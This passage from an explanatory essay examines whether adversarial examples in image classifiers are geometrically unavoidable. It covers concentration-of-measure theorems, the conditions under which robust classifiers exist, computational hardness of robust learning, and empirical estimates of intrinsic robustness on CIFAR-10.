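4. Birds might be unusually common among the safe points. If *V* is the highest density of birds anywhere on the sphere, relative to an even spread, then the probability that a random bird is safe is at most *V* times the safe area, or *V* · √(π/8) · exp(−(*n* − 1)ε²/2).

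If birds are spread evenly over the sphere in 3,072 dimensions, fewer than one in seven million is safe from a step of 0.1. For each of the rest, the classifier either mislabels the bird or gives a different label to some point within 0.1 of it.

The proof relies on the corrupted-instance definition, so it never uses the correct label of the altered point. This lets the theorem cover a perfect classifier, but it also weakens the theorem as an argument about concepts.

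The guarantee depends heavily on the factor *V*. Suppose birds evenly fill the cap north of latitude 5.3 degrees. In 3,072 dimensions, this cap is about one part in seven million of the sphere, so *V* is about seven million and the guarantee for a step of 0.1 vanishes. It should vanish, because a classifier with its boundary at the equator keeps every bird at least 5.3 degrees, or 0.093, from any other label.

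### Images in a cube

If each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image can be anything from 0 to 1, the possible images fill a cube rather than a sphere. Which sets grow most slowly in a cube depends on their volume and on ε, so Shafahi and colleagues used the inequality for Gaussian data. They replace each coordinate *t* of a Gaussian point by Φ(*t*), which turns Gaussian data into data spread evenly over the cube. Since the slope of Φ is never more than 1/√(2π), or about 0.4, this multiplies every distance by at most about 0.4. Expanding a set by ε in the cube therefore covers at least as large a share of the data as expanding the matching Gaussian set by about 2.5ε.

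For any class whose label covers at most half of the cube, the share of its images that are either mislabelled or within an ℓ2 distance ε of another label is at least

1 − *U* · exp(−πε²)/(2πε).

Here *U* is the class's highest density, which is 1 if the class covers the whole cube evenly. The published theorem has −2πε² in the exponent, but Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues point out that this is a typo and that the proof yields −πε².

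For *U* = 1 and ε = 1, the subtracted term is 0.0432/6.283, or about 0.007, so at least 99.3% of the class is mislabelled or within 1 of a point with another label. Two random points in this cube are about 22.6 apart, so 1 is less than a twentieth of the typical distance. An attacker could move an image that far by changing every value by fewer than five brightness levels out of 255.

But no classifier can be perfect if one of the classes has *U* = 1, because that class covers the whole cube evenly and so overlaps every other class. A classifier that gives the class's label to half of the cube mislabels half of the class's members. If two classes don't overlap and each evenly fills half of the cube, *U* is 2 and the guarantee is 98.6%. This case makes the theorem seem so damaging, because a perfect classifier exists and still gives a different label to some point close to nearly every image.

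The guarantee quickly weakens if a class keeps to a smaller part of the cube. Suppose that every value in its images stays within a certain share of the full range, and that the class is even within those limits. The cube formula then gives:

| Share of the range that each value uses | *U* | ε needed to cover 99% of the class | Typical distance between two of its images |
|---|---|---|---|
| all of it | 1 | 0.95 | 22.6 |
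| all but one brightness step of 255 | about 175,000 | 2.1 | 22.5 |
| nine-tenths | about 4 × 10¹⁴⁰ | 10.2 | 20.4 |
| half | about 6 × 10⁹²⁴ | 26 | 11.3 |

Removing a single brightness step barely changes the pictures, but the theorem then guarantees nothing at ε = 1. The distance needed for a guarantee grows only with the square root of the logarithm of *U*, which limits the weakening at first. But when each value is confined to half of its range, the theorem guarantees another label only at a distance more than twice that between two random members of the class.

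As with Gaussian data, the guarantee is weak for ℓ∞ distance. Suppose that all 3,072 values vary evenly and independently between 0 and 1, and that an image counts as "light" if its first value is above 0.5 and as "dark" otherwise. An attacker who may change every value by up to 8/255 gains nothing by changing the other 3,071. Only the 6.3% of images whose first value is within 8/255 of 0.5 can change class. A theorem about every classifier has to hold for this one, so for two equal classes it can't guarantee that more than 6.3% of images can change class.

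The formula above gives no guarantee at this limit. Shafahi and colleagues give a tighter version that accounts for how little of the cube a label covers, and it yields the same 6.3%. With a thousand equal classes filling the cube, it yields about 23%. The guarantees for ℓ2 and ℓ∞ are the same function of ε, but a step of 1 is small next to an ℓ2 distance of 22.6, while in ℓ∞ distance it is the whole range of brightness.

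Attackers do better when they can change a few values by any amount. Another theorem in the paper implies that, for a class that covers the cube evenly, they can succeed on 99% of its images by changing 128 of the 3,072 values.

### Images generated from random codes

Photographs are far from evenly spread over the cube, so a theorem that depends on *U* may imply little about them. Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, avoided this problem by assuming that an image generator produces the data. The generator turns a list of *d* independent Gaussian random numbers, called a code, into a picture, and it has to be smooth. In the simplest version of this condition, there is a constant *L* such that moving the code any distance moves the picture at most *L* times as far.

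Any classifier of the pictures also divides up the codes, since each code leads to a picture with some label. The codes are Gaussian, so the inequality for Gaussian data applies to them directly, and a short step between codes is at most *L* times as long between pictures. If no label covers more than half of the generated pictures, the share whose label changes within a distance ε is at least

1 − √(π/2) · exp(−(ε/*L*)²/2).

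For ε = 2*L*, this is 83%. Fawzi and his co-authors scale the pictures so that their average length (their distance from an all-zero image) equals that of the codes, which is about √*d*. If *L* is 1, a change of 2*L* is about 20% of a picture's length for codes of 100 numbers, and 2% for codes of 10,000. These percentages do not depend on the number of pixels. The guarantee covers relatively small changes when the pictures vary smoothly in a great many independent ways.

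The density *U* doesn't appear either, so the generated pictures may occupy a vanishingly small share of the cube. But *L* brings back the difficulty. If the pictures of birds are far from the pictures of frogs, with nothing in between, a smooth generator can't produce both, because a path from a bird's code to a frog's code must pass through pictures that are neither. The general form of the theorem permits jumps, but then provides no guarantee at distances shorter than the jump.

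Fawzi and his co-authors trained generators that turn a code of 100 numbers into an image, using CIFAR-10 and photographs of house numbers. For CIFAR-10, the theorem implied that at least a quarter of the pictures change label within 10% of an image's length. For two ordinary networks, a quarter changed label within about 0.02%, and for an adversarially trained one, within 0.2%. These distances are 50 to 500 times smaller than the theorem's limit. For house numbers, the limit was 36%, and the measured distances were between 0.4% and 1.4%. The estimate of the generators' smoothness was cautious, so the true limits may be lower. Still, a network that reached these limits would be far harder to fool than the networks tested.

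Another of their theorems suggests where some of the gap comes from. When the attacker could use only pictures that the generator can produce, fooling the two ordinary CIFAR-10 networks took changes of about 0.5% to 0.6% of an image's length, 20 to 30 times larger than without the restriction. Geometry doesn't require such a difference, because any classifier can be turned into one that labels each picture as the original labels the nearest generated picture. The new classifier treats all generated pictures as before, but an unrestricted attack on it needs a change at least half as large as a restricted one. The ordinary networks' extra weakness to pictures that the generator would never produce therefore comes from the networks themselves.

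### When a perfect classifier changes its label

Both results concern label changes. Diochnos and colleagues remark that, in the result by Fawzi and his co-authors, a changed prediction doesn't guarantee that the altered input is misclassified. A perfect classifier changes its label only where the correct label changes, so it also classifies the altered input correctly.

The "light" and "dark" images show how harmless this can be. Every image is within 0.5 of the other class, so the cube theorem's prediction holds easily. A classifier that looks only at the first value still labels every image correctly, before and after any attack. When the attacker darkens that value past the halfway point, the image becomes a dark one, and the classifier labels it dark.

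For photographs, the correct label is whatever people would say, so consider what people see when a perfect classifier changes its label within ε.

A change to a picture can sound small and still change which object people see. In *Revisiting Adversarial Risk*, Suggala, Prasad and colleagues (2018) show handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 pictures whose true label changes after an ℓ2 change of at most 6, or after a change to 4.5% of the pixels. They argue that such a change should not count as adversarial. Under their definition, a change is adversarial only if a reference classifier, which for pictures is human vision, keeps its label and the classifier under attack does not. They prove that, under this definition, the most accurate classifier possible is also among the most robust, provided that the reference labels are themselves the most accurate ones.

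A classifier is wrong if its prediction stays the same when a change to the image changes the true label. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, call these failures "invariance-based" adversarial examples. Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality*, give the example of a photograph of a rose hip. Noise, blur and stronger colours can each change some value by 240/255 and still leave a rose hip, while another change of the same ℓ∞ size turns the picture into something else. Any limit on ℓ∞ size that includes the first three changes also includes the fourth, so a classifier that predicts "rose hip" for every change within the limit gets the fourth wrong.

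If people see different objects in the two images, premise D2 of the concept-divergence argument is false for that pair. The argument relies instead on pictures like the altered panda, which people still see as a panda, and a theorem that predicts real changes of object doesn't explain those.

Alternatively, people might see the same object as before. Then the correct label hasn't changed, and a perfect classifier wouldn't have changed its label either. A theorem about every classifier also applies to the labels that people give. If its assumptions held for photographs, nearly every photograph would be a short distance from one that people label differently. So if people see the same object after any small change to most photographs, the assumptions must be false for photographs.

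The cube theorem shows how far the assumptions would have to fail. Suppose that for 90% of bird photographs, people still say "bird" after any ℓ2 change of up to 1.74, the length of the usual 8/255 change. The guarantee for people's labels can then be at most 10%, which requires *U* to be at least about 130,000. *U* depends on the bird photographs and not on who or what classifies them, so the guarantee for a neural network at the same distance is also at most 10%. An attacker can fool an undefended network on practically every picture, so the theorem would account for at most a tenth of these successes.

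Fawzi and his co-authors concluded from their result that either small changes exist that fool people as well, or smooth generators with high-dimensional codes can't produce the distribution of natural images. They found no conflict with people's robustness for codes of 100 numbers, because the guaranteed distances were still large, but expected one if more complex pictures needed much longer codes. Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, take people's robustness as a sign that natural images are concentrated in a tiny share of the space, where the theorems can fail to guarantee that small changes will fool a classifier.

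The two possibilities also appear in a theorem that Fawzi and his co-authors offered to explain why one altered picture often fools several networks. The theorem assumes that no label covers more than about half of the generated pictures. If two classifiers disagree on at most a share δ of these pictures, then for at least 83% − 2δ of them, a single change of size up to 2*L* alters both classifiers' labels. If a network and a person disagree on 1% of pictures, for example, then for at least 81% of pictures some small change would alter both the network's label and the person's. An adversarial example, by contrast, alters the network's label but not the person's.

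### Ambiguous pictures and uncertain labels

A defender of the geometric reply could object that "people see a different object" and "people see the same object" leave out ambiguous pictures, such as those that could show either a dog or a wolf. A classifier that has to choose will draw a line somewhere among these pictures, and a change too small for people to notice can move a picture across the line and alter its label. This would happen even to a classifier that always sides with the majority, at the point where the share of people who say "dog" falls from 51% to 49%, and nobody would conclude from this that the classifier had an alien concept of a dog.

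This is true, and it shows that an imperceptible change can alter the correct label. But it helps the geometric reply only if almost every photograph is close to an ambiguous one. An anonymous referee raised this point in the reviews that the machine-learning conference NeurIPS published with *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (2018). The referee considered a generator of human faces. Blending the codes of two people gives a plausible face that could pass for either. Such blends are common when the codes are Gaussian, because the sum of two random codes, divided by √2, has the same distribution as a single random code. Photographs of real people don't include these blends. The referee concluded that the theorem measures how much the generator blends the classes together, and that this is probably unrelated to why networks fail on pictures whose classes are well separated.

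The altered picture might also have no correct label. Most of the cube is static, and a classifier that must give every point one of ten labels has to draw boundaries through it. Shafahi and colleagues mention a "don't know" label as a way to escape their theorems, though an attacker could still alter pictures so that they receive that label. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024), a textbook, adds a label for nonsensical inputs to the ground truth and requires an adversarial example to belong to the same meaningful class as the original. Under that definition, a boundary through static isn't a mistake about birds unless people would still see a bird there, in which case "bird" is the correct label.

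A more radical defence is that the ground truth is uncertain everywhere, so that each picture has only a probability of being a dog. For this case, *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) counts an altered picture as an adversarial example only if the original label is still the most probable one. A classifier that always chooses the most probable label then has no adversarial examples, even if many people would disagree with it. *Label Noise in Adversarial Training* (2021) considers an attack on an ideal classifier that outputs the true probabilities. The attack can change the classifier's output, but only by changing the true probabilities, so the mistake would be to treat the old label as equally certain.

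Uncertainty does make it harder to say which concept is correct. Chowdhury and Urner (2021), in *On the (Un-)Avoidability of Adversarial Examples*, judge a change of label by whether the most accurate classifier possible would also make it. They construct a case in which that classifier and the most robust one disagree on half of all inputs, even though their error rates are almost equal. This can happen only if the labels on the disputed half are close to coin tosses, since otherwise one classifier would do noticeably worse. This defence would therefore cover an ordinary photograph of a panda only if its label were about that uncertain.

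In the most promising defence, the defender argues only that adversarial examples are very hard to avoid for an almost correct concept, rather than unavoidable for a correct one. Suppose that *U* is modest, so that the correct boundary between classes passes within ε of almost every photograph. A network with nearly the right concept will put its boundary in nearly the right place. Wherever that boundary falls slightly short, there is a thin layer of pictures that people label as before and the network gets wrong. These are true adversarial examples, and they could lie close to a great many photographs, but they would reveal only that the boundary is a little off. This is enough to answer the gross version of the concept-divergence argument.

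This defence makes a prediction that the others don't. If the network's boundary is only slightly misplaced, the correct boundary must be just beyond it, so an attack that went a little further should change what people see. The altered panda would have to be a borderline case, and it doesn't look like one. The section "What has been measured on real images" covers tests of people on attacked pictures. If people's labels stay the same well beyond the distances at which networks fail, the correct boundary isn't close to most photographs, and human labelling is itself an example of a robust classifier.

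## When a robust classifier exists

If human labelling of photographs is robust, premise G3 is false for them. Pal and colleagues showed that a robust classifier can exist only if at least one class lies within an exponentially small share of the space's volume, a property we can call localisation. If the classes' regions are also far enough apart, a robust classifier does exist. Pal and colleagues call localisation "concentration", which is confusing because data spread evenly over a high-dimensional cube show concentration of measure but aren't localised.

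They use ℓ2 distance and the corrupted-instance definition of a successful attack, and they scale the space to a ball of radius 1.

### Small volumes and wide gaps

Suppose an attacker who can move inputs by up to ε succeeds on at most a share δ of them. Then for at least one class, say "bird", the attacker succeeds on at most a share δ of the members. Let *A* be the region that the classifier labels "bird". A bird is safe from the attacker only if every point within ε of it is also in *A*. The safe birds therefore all lie in the core of *A*, the part that remains after removing an outer layer of thickness ε.

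The Brunn–Minkowski inequality, a classical theorem about adding sets, limits the size of this core. The sum *E* + *F* consists of every point that results from adding a point of *E* to a point of *F*, and in *n* dimensions

vol(*E* + *F*)^(1/*n*) ≥ vol(*E*)^(1/*n*) + vol(*F*)^(1/*n*).

Let *E* be the core and *F* a ball of radius ε around the origin. Their sum stays inside *A*. The ball has at least ε*ⁿ* times the volume of *A*, because *A* fits inside a ball of radius 1. Putting these facts into the inequality gives

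vol(core) ≤ (1 − ε)*ⁿ* · vol(*A*) ≤ exp(−ε*n*) · vol(*A*).

Taking 1% off the radius of an orange leaves 97% of its volume. Doing the same to a ball in 3,072 dimensions leaves about four parts in 10¹⁴, and a robust classifier for birds can exist only if nearly all bird images fit into a core that small.

The theorem covers only one class unless the classes are about equally common. If 95% of pictures show dogs and 5% show cats, a classifier that always answers "dog" classifies 95% of them correctly, no matter how far an attacker moves them. Its robustness therefore implies nothing about where the cat pictures lie.

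Localisation is also easier to achieve than "exponentially small" suggests. The proof assumes that the data stay at least ε away from the edge of the ball, and any such data fit into a share (1 − ε)*ⁿ* of the ball, whether or not a robust classifier exists. Without this assumption, a robust classifier can exist even when the data are not localised. The "light" and "dark" images of the previous section fill the whole cube, right up to its faces, yet a classifier that uses only the first value is still robust to an ℓ2 step of 0.05 on 90% of them.

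Localisation is not enough by itself, because two classes could share the same tiny region. Pal and colleagues therefore add a condition on the separation between classes. If each class has a region that contains all but a share δ of its members, and at most a share γ of its members lie within 2ε of another class's region, then some classifier withstands steps of up to ε on all but a share δ + γ of inputs. This classifier assigns each class's label to every point within ε of that class's region, except points that are also within ε of another's.

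This argument depends only on the gaps between classes, not on volumes. For example, Gilmer's two spheres are 0.3 apart, so a classifier with its boundary at radius 1.15 is robust to every perturbation smaller than 0.15, in any number of dimensions.

But two classes that are far apart in a high-dimensional cube can't both fill much of it. By the inequality behind the cube theorem, two equally large regions can each fill at most 10.5% of the cube if they are 1 apart, and at most 0.0085% if they are 3 apart.

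### A class heaped around one point

Pal and colleagues illustrate this with a sphere of radius 1, the same setting as the theorem that seemed to make adversarial examples unavoidable. The birds all lie within 0.1 of a point *P* on the sphere, measured along the surface, and their distances from *P* are spread evenly between 0 and 0.1. The other class covers the rest of the sphere evenly.

A ring of points close to *P* has almost no area in high dimensions, yet it holds as many birds as an equally wide ring further out. The density of birds therefore grows without limit towards *P*. This makes the factor *V* in the sphere theorem infinite, so the theorem gives no guarantee here.

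A flat cut through the sphere at distance 0.1 from *P* separates the classes perfectly. An attacker who can move a bird by up to ε can reach the cut only if the bird starts within ε of it, and a fraction ε/0.1 of the birds do. The table compares this with birds that cover the sphere evenly in 3,072 dimensions.

| Step | Evenly spread birds open to attack, for any classifier whose "bird" label covers at most half the sphere | Birds near *P* open to attack, for the flat cut |
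|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | at least 46% | 10% |
| 0.05 | at least 98.7% | 50% |
| 0.1 | at least 99.99998% | 100% |

The flat cut is robust only against steps well below 0.1, so the example is less impressive than it sounds. But the share ε/0.1 would be the same in a hundred dimensions or a million. The other class is even safer, because almost all of its points lie near the equator, about 1.47 from the cut.

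A variant also concentrates the other class around the opposite pole, with no points beyond the equator. This leaves a gap of 1.47 between the classes, so no perturbation of up to 0.73 can move a point across a decision boundary placed halfway between them.

### The same digits with more pixels

Shafahi and colleagues themselves give a simple argument against blaming the number of dimensions for adversarial examples. MNIST is a standard collection of handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 pixels. Replacing every pixel with a *b* by *b* block of identical pixels multiplies the number of dimensions by *b*², from 784 to 12,544 when *b* = 4. They proved that the ℓ2 change needed to defeat every possible classifier grows by a factor of exactly *b*. The distances between the images also grow by a factor of *b*, so the task is no harder.

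The proof converts each kind of classifier into the other. A classifier for large digits can handle small ones by enlarging them first. A change of length ε then becomes a change of length *b*ε, because each altered pixel appears *b*² times. So if every classifier for small digits fails at ε, every classifier for large digits fails at *b*ε. Conversely, a classifier for small digits can handle large ones by averaging each block of pixels, which shrinks any change to at most 1/*b* of its length.

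With ordinary training, networks for the enlarged digits were far easier to fool than networks for the originals. By the theorem, the best classifier could do equally well on both, so the extra weakness must come from the training.

Adversarially trained networks did follow it. The change they could withstand doubled when the side of the image went from 28 to 56 pixels, and doubled again at 112. Shafahi and colleagues suspect that these networks are close to the best possible, but networks that all fell short of the best by the same factor would also show this doubling.

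Shafahi and colleagues also compared 56-by-56-pixel images of digits (3,136 dimensions) with CIFAR-10 photographs (3,072 dimensions). Both tasks have ten classes, but the CIFAR-10 networks were much easier to fool, with or without adversarial training. Neighbouring pixels are less strongly correlated in photographs than in digits, so the photograph classes probably spread over more of the cube. Shafahi and colleagues attribute at least part of the difference to this, which would make the complexity of the images more important than their size.

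### Thin surfaces and the option to abstain

The enlarged digits have no volume in their cube, because the pixels in a block never differ. Many researchers think photographs also lie on or near a thin surface. When a class has no volume, its density *U* is infinite and the cube theorem gives no guarantee. Shafahi and colleagues reply that one can thicken the surface by adding a little random noise to every pixel, then attack the noisy images. The thickened class has a finite density, so the theorem applies again.

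Theorems that guarantee adversarial examples can give distances too large to be useful. In an extreme case, a class contains only one picture of CIFAR-10 size and copies of it with noise of up to 8/255 in each value. These pictures fill a small cube with sides of 0.063. A theorem by Shafahi and colleagues guarantees that a class has at least one member within ε of a different label if the class fills at least ½ · exp(−πε²) of the cube of all possible pictures. For this class, ε must be at least about 52, while the two most different pictures possible are 55.4 apart. Shafahi and colleagues warn that a guarantee of this kind may hold only for a large ε.

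A class can still be vulnerable when the cube theorem guarantees nothing about it. Suppose that 3,067 of the values vary freely and evenly, and the other five are always mid-grey. After the same thickening, *U* is about a million, and the theorem gives no guarantee at a distance of 1.74. But we can ignore the five grey values and apply the theorem to the other 3,067. It then shows that, for any label that covers at most half of these images, nearly every image of the class is within 1.74 of one with another label. This happens because the images still vary freely in thousands of directions along the thin surface. For thin data, vulnerability depends on how fast sets grow along the surface, which is roughly what the theorem by Fawzi and his co-authors about image generators measures.

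If a classifier may answer "don't know", a successful attack can be weaker evidence of an alien concept, because changing "panda" to "don't know" doesn't make the classifier label the panda a gibbon. How much the classifier loses by abstaining depends on the gaps between classes. If the classes are more than 2ε apart, the classifier can give every point within ε of a class that class's label and abstain elsewhere, so moving a member of a class by ε doesn't cause an abstention or change its label.

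If two classes fill the cube evenly between them, a classifier can abstain on some images so that a step of 1 never turns one class's label into the other's. This requires the two labelled regions to be at least 1 apart. If the regions are equally large, they together cover at most 21% of the cube, so the classifier must abstain on at least 79% of unaltered images.

### Robust classifiers that nobody can train

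A robust classifier may exist even though no practical training method finds it. Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018), in *Adversarial examples from computational constraints*, list four possible reasons why all known classifiers are vulnerable: no robust classifier exists, finding one takes too much data, finding one takes too much computation, or nobody has found the right algorithm yet. They count people's robustness as evidence that robust classifiers exist.

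They also doubt that data are the main obstacle. If a list of candidates contains a robust classifier, the number of examples needed to find one nearly as good grows only with the logarithm of the list's length. For a list of 2^3,072 candidates, that number is roughly proportional to 3,072, but trying the candidates one by one would take exponentially long.

"Adversarial Examples from Computational Constraints" shows that computation can be a real obstacle to learning a robust classifier. It constructs a task with two classes that lie far apart in a few hidden directions. These directions are very hard to find because many of the simple statistics of each class match those of ordinary Gaussian data. A simple linear rule also tells the classes apart, but not robustly. The paper proves that no algorithm can efficiently learn a robust classifier for this task if it uses only averages over the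 data. Most known learning methods work this way, including the gradient descent used to train neural networks.

*Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators* (Bubeck, Lee and colleagues, 2018) replaced this restriction on algorithms with a standard cryptographic assumption. *Computational Limitations in Robust Classification and Win-Win Results* (Degwekar, Nakkiran and Vaikuntanathan, 2019) describes the task. Each input is a string of bits. In one class, the first bit is 0 and the rest comes from a pseudorandom generator, a program that stretches a short random string into a longer one that looks random. In the other class, the first bit is 1 and the rest is truly random. A learner that reads only the first bit is always right unless an attacker changes that bit, in which case nobody can efficiently tell the classes apart without the generator's secret key.

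This fragile learner has learned "starts with 0" instead of the right concept, "comes from the generator". The difficulty of the task explains why a learner would learn the shortcut, but doesn't bring the shortcut any closer to the right concept. Such results therefore support the concept-divergence argument more than the geometric reply, though they remove the hope that better training would easily fix the problem.

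Degwekar and colleagues also constructed tasks for which robust classifiers exist but all take too long to run. Someone could then know exactly what defines each class and still be unable to apply the definition to an attacked input. If having a concept means knowing the rule rather than being able to sort inputs by it, a learner with the right concept could be fragile on these tasks.

Image classification is probably not one of these tasks. Degwekar and colleagues proved that if a task has an efficient robust classifier that is hard to learn, the task can be used to build a one-way function, a basic ingredient of cryptography. They would be very surprised if image classification could be used this way, so they lean towards the view that robust image classifiers are learnable and the right algorithm hasn't been found yet. However, their definition of "hard to learn" requires a single attack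 that defeats every efficient learner, so image classification could still be hard in some milder way.

*On the Hardness of Robust Classification* (2019) found that efficient robust learning can be hard even for very simple concepts, such as "all of these switches are on", if the attacker is strong enough. It suggests that requiring a classifier to be correct everywhere in a ball around each input may be "asking for too much". Premise D4 of the concept-divergence argument requires this of anything that shares our concept.

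### Networks that would have to be enormous

Neural networks may also be poorly suited to learning a robust classifier. *Can We Rely on AI?* (Higham, 2023) cites a result by Bastounis and colleagues that training a network of fixed design must sometimes produce an inaccurate or unstable one, even though stable networks exist. *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2022) shows that if the classes are well separated, a network with roughly as many weights as there are numbers in the training set can be robust on every training example. But robustness on new examples can require a network whose size is exponential in the number of dimensions, even when a flat boundary separates the classes.

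The proof uses a grid of points that lie a tiny distance above or below a flat surface, in an arbitrary pattern. Each point's class depends on which side it is on. With five positions along each of 3,071 axes, there are about 10^2,146 points. An ordinary classifier needs only the flat surface as its boundary, but a robust one has to give each point's label to everything around it, on both sides of the surface, so it has to store the whole pattern. For most such patterns, no network of reasonable size can do this.

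Whether the small network with the flat boundary is wrong depends on the ground truth. If "above" and "below" are the correct labels everywhere, a point that crosses the surface changes class, and the small network is always correct. Its failures then count as errors only under definitions that keep a point's original label after it moves. If instead every input should have the label of the nearest grid point, the correct concept is a list of about 10^2,146 arbitrary facts, and the small network has learned a different, much simpler concept.

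Li and colleagues suspect that robust accuracy drops on new images because of the limits of practical networks rather than of training algorithms. Their theorem shows this only for the worst arrangements of data. They also show that if the data lie on a surface with few dimensions, the network's size can be exponential in the surface's dimension instead. But this result covers only attacks that stay on the surface, and attacks on image classifiers usually don't.

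### An accurate and robust learner for Gaussian data

*Geometrically Constrained Learning I* (Lange, Marcussen and Vasilyan, November 2026) gives an algorithm that learns accurate and robust classifiers when the inputs are Gaussian. The target is a classifier for which at most a fraction *Kr* of inputs lies within distance *r* of the boundary, for every *r*. A smaller *K* means a more robust target.

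The standard method for learning such a target fits a polynomial to the labels and classifies each input by whether the polynomial's value is above a threshold. The resulting classifier can be almost as accurate as the best target but still be fragile, because its boundary runs very close to a large share of inputs. The new algorithm gives the polynomial an extra coordinate that roughly represents distance to the boundary. It requires the polynomial to change at least as fast along this coordinate as in any direction in the input space. The polynomial's values at +*r* and −*r* on the new coordinate then approximately bracket all its values within *r* of the input, so the algorithm can limit fragility without searching for attacks. For small *r*, the algorithm takes about as long as the standard method.

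The standard method is the best example so far of a learner that is fragile even though it has nearly the right concept. It agrees with a robust target on almost all inputs, and its adversarial examples mainly show that its boundary is badly placed. But high-dimensional geometry doesn't make this fragility unavoidable, since the new algorithm avoids it on the same data.

Gaussian data allow only modest robustness. Any classifier that splits the data into two equal classes has at least half of all inputs within 0.67 of its boundary, which in 3,072 dimensions is less than 1% of the typical distance between inputs. The algorithm is also far too slow for images. Its running time grows as a power of the number of dimensions, with an exponent on the order of 100 for *K* = 1 and an extra error of 10%.

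Lange and colleagues add that without any assumption about the data, learning can require exponentially many examples. For example, the inputs might be clustered around a huge number of points, all far apart, with arbitrary labels. Labelling each input like the nearest of these points would be robust, but a learner would have to see a large share of the points to know their labels. People learn to recognise birds from far fewer examples, so the labels of photographs can't be arbitrary in this way.

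## What has been measured on real images

Whether the theorems explain the failures of real networks depends on how photographs are distributed, which several groups have tried to measure. In *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, Mahloujifar and colleagues asked how robust a classifier of real images could be if it made a realistic number of errors, all on the inputs hardest for an attacker to reach.

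Suppose that a region of the image space contains 5% of all photographs and that its ε-expansion contains only 6%. A classifier that gives a wrong label everywhere in this region and the label people would give everywhere else has an error rate of 5%, and an attacker can fool it on only 6% of photographs. A theorem about every classifier has to hold for this one, so concentration of measure can't force the attacker's success rate above 6%. If a real network has the same error rate but attackers can fool it on every photograph, their success on the other 94% must have a different cause. The 6% limit also applies to more accurate classifiers, because a classifier that errs only in part of the region is no easier to fool.

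### Error regions that barely grow

Photographs form clusters, and an error region that comes within ε of a dense cluster covers much of that cluster when the region expands by ε. Mahloujifar and colleagues therefore keep the error region away from the clusters. Their search selects the images with the closest neighbours, groups them, and draws a box around each group. The error region is everything more than ε away from the boxes, so an attacker who can move an image by at most ε cannot move one from inside a box into the error region.

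For CIFAR-10 at the usual limit of 8/255, the best region found used 40 boxes. It held 5.94% of the images not used in the search, and its expansion held 18.13%. An adversarially trained network used for comparison had a 12.70% error rate, and attackers could fool it on 52.96% of images. A region with a similar share of images, 14.22%, held 29.21% after expansion, so concentration could account for at most slightly more than half of that network's failures. On MNIST digits, the same comparison gave 8.28% for the region and 10.70% for the network, which made the network look nearly as robust as possible.

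It looked that way because boxes are a poor choice of shape. *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces* uses half-spaces, the regions on one side of a flat boundary. An error region at the far end of a direction in which the images vary a lot grows slowly, so the search tries the principal components of the dataset (its independent directions of variation, starting with the largest) and several modified versions of each. For each direction, it places the boundary to cut off the required share of images, and it keeps the half-space that grows least. The paper first tests both methods on Gaussian data with a known answer, where the best region with 5% of the data grows to 25.95%. The half-space search found a region that grew to 26.37%, while the best region from the box search grew to 89.75%.

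The table gives the share of test images inside each region before and after expansion.

| Images | ℓ∞ limit | Boxes | Half-space |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 0.3 | 1.15% → 7.24% | 1.25% → 1.75% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 0.3 | 6.13% → 18.87% | 5.24% → 8.01% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.01 | 8.83% → 10.17% | 5.23% → 5.56% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 5.94% → 18.13% | 5.22% → 6.28% |
| CIFAR-10 | 16/255 | 5.28% → 28.83% | 5.19% → 7.34% |

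A classifier that gets 5.22% of CIFAR-10 photographs wrong could therefore, in principle, get only about one more photograph in a hundred wrong under attack at 8/255. The undefended network that Salvatore and colleagues examined has this error rate, but attackers fool it on every photograph.

These results are for ℓ∞ distance. ℓ2 distance is a harder test, because geometry forces close errors for Gaussian data in ℓ2 but not in ℓ∞. If photographs were static, with a standard deviation of a quarter of the range in each value, any classifier with a 5% error rate would have an error within 0.98 of about 99% of images. For CIFAR-10, Mahloujifar and colleagues found a region of five balls that contained 5.12% of test images. Expanding the region by 0.98 raised that share to only 6.56%, and a half-space gave a similar result. Photographs differ from static because they vary greatly in a few directions,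 like the Gaussian data with one long direction. Overall brightness is probably one of these directions. Raising every value by 15% of the range moves a CIFAR-10 image by 8.3, and a snow scene and a night scene differ by more than that.

The half-space estimate could be wrong for three reasons: the best region may not be a half-space, the search may miss the best half-space, and the data are only a sample. The first two can only make photographs look more concentrated than they are, because a better region would grow less. Sampling error could go in either direction, but the researchers searched on one half of the images and tested on the other, and the CIFAR-10 result at 8/255 varied by only about 0.13 percentage points over five random splits. A more serious limit is that the estimate holds only for pictures from the same source as CIFAR-10, a curated collection of small photographs.

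### Errors that a real classifier might make

The imagined classifier is also strange. It might misclassify only the photographs that are brightest in one corner. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* makes this objection with an example of two Gaussian classes. In that example, the error region that grows most slowly is at the far end of one class, where every input is easy to classify. Real classifiers fail mostly on hard inputs near the boundary between the classes.

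The researchers therefore searched for slow-growing regions of photographs that people find ambiguous. They used CIFAR-10H, a dataset with labels from many people for each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test photographs. To get a photograph's uncertainty score, they subtracted the share of people who chose the official label from 1, then added the share who chose the most popular other label. If 90% of people label a cat photograph "cat" and 10% label it "dog", its score is 0.2. More than 80% of the photographs score below 0.1. The photographs that leading robust networks misclassify have average scores between 0.17 and 0.23, so the researchers accepted only regions with an average score of at least 0.17.

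At 8/255 and an error rate of 8%, this lowered the estimated limit on robust accuracy from about 90% to about 82%. The best network at the time had roughly that error rate and a robust accuracy of 66%. The true limit may be higher than 82%, because the search again returned a single region, and a better search might find one that grows less. Concentration and ambiguity together therefore explain at most about ten of the 26 percentage points that this network lost to attackers.

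Excluding ambiguous photographs doesn't help much, either. Letting another robust network abstain on the 2% with the highest scores raised its robust accuracy only from 59.5% to 60.4%. Without abstaining, it failed on about 40% of the attacked photographs, but fewer than 20% of all photographs score 0.1 or more. At least half of its failures were therefore on photographs that almost everyone agrees about when they are unaltered.

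### Pictures from image generators

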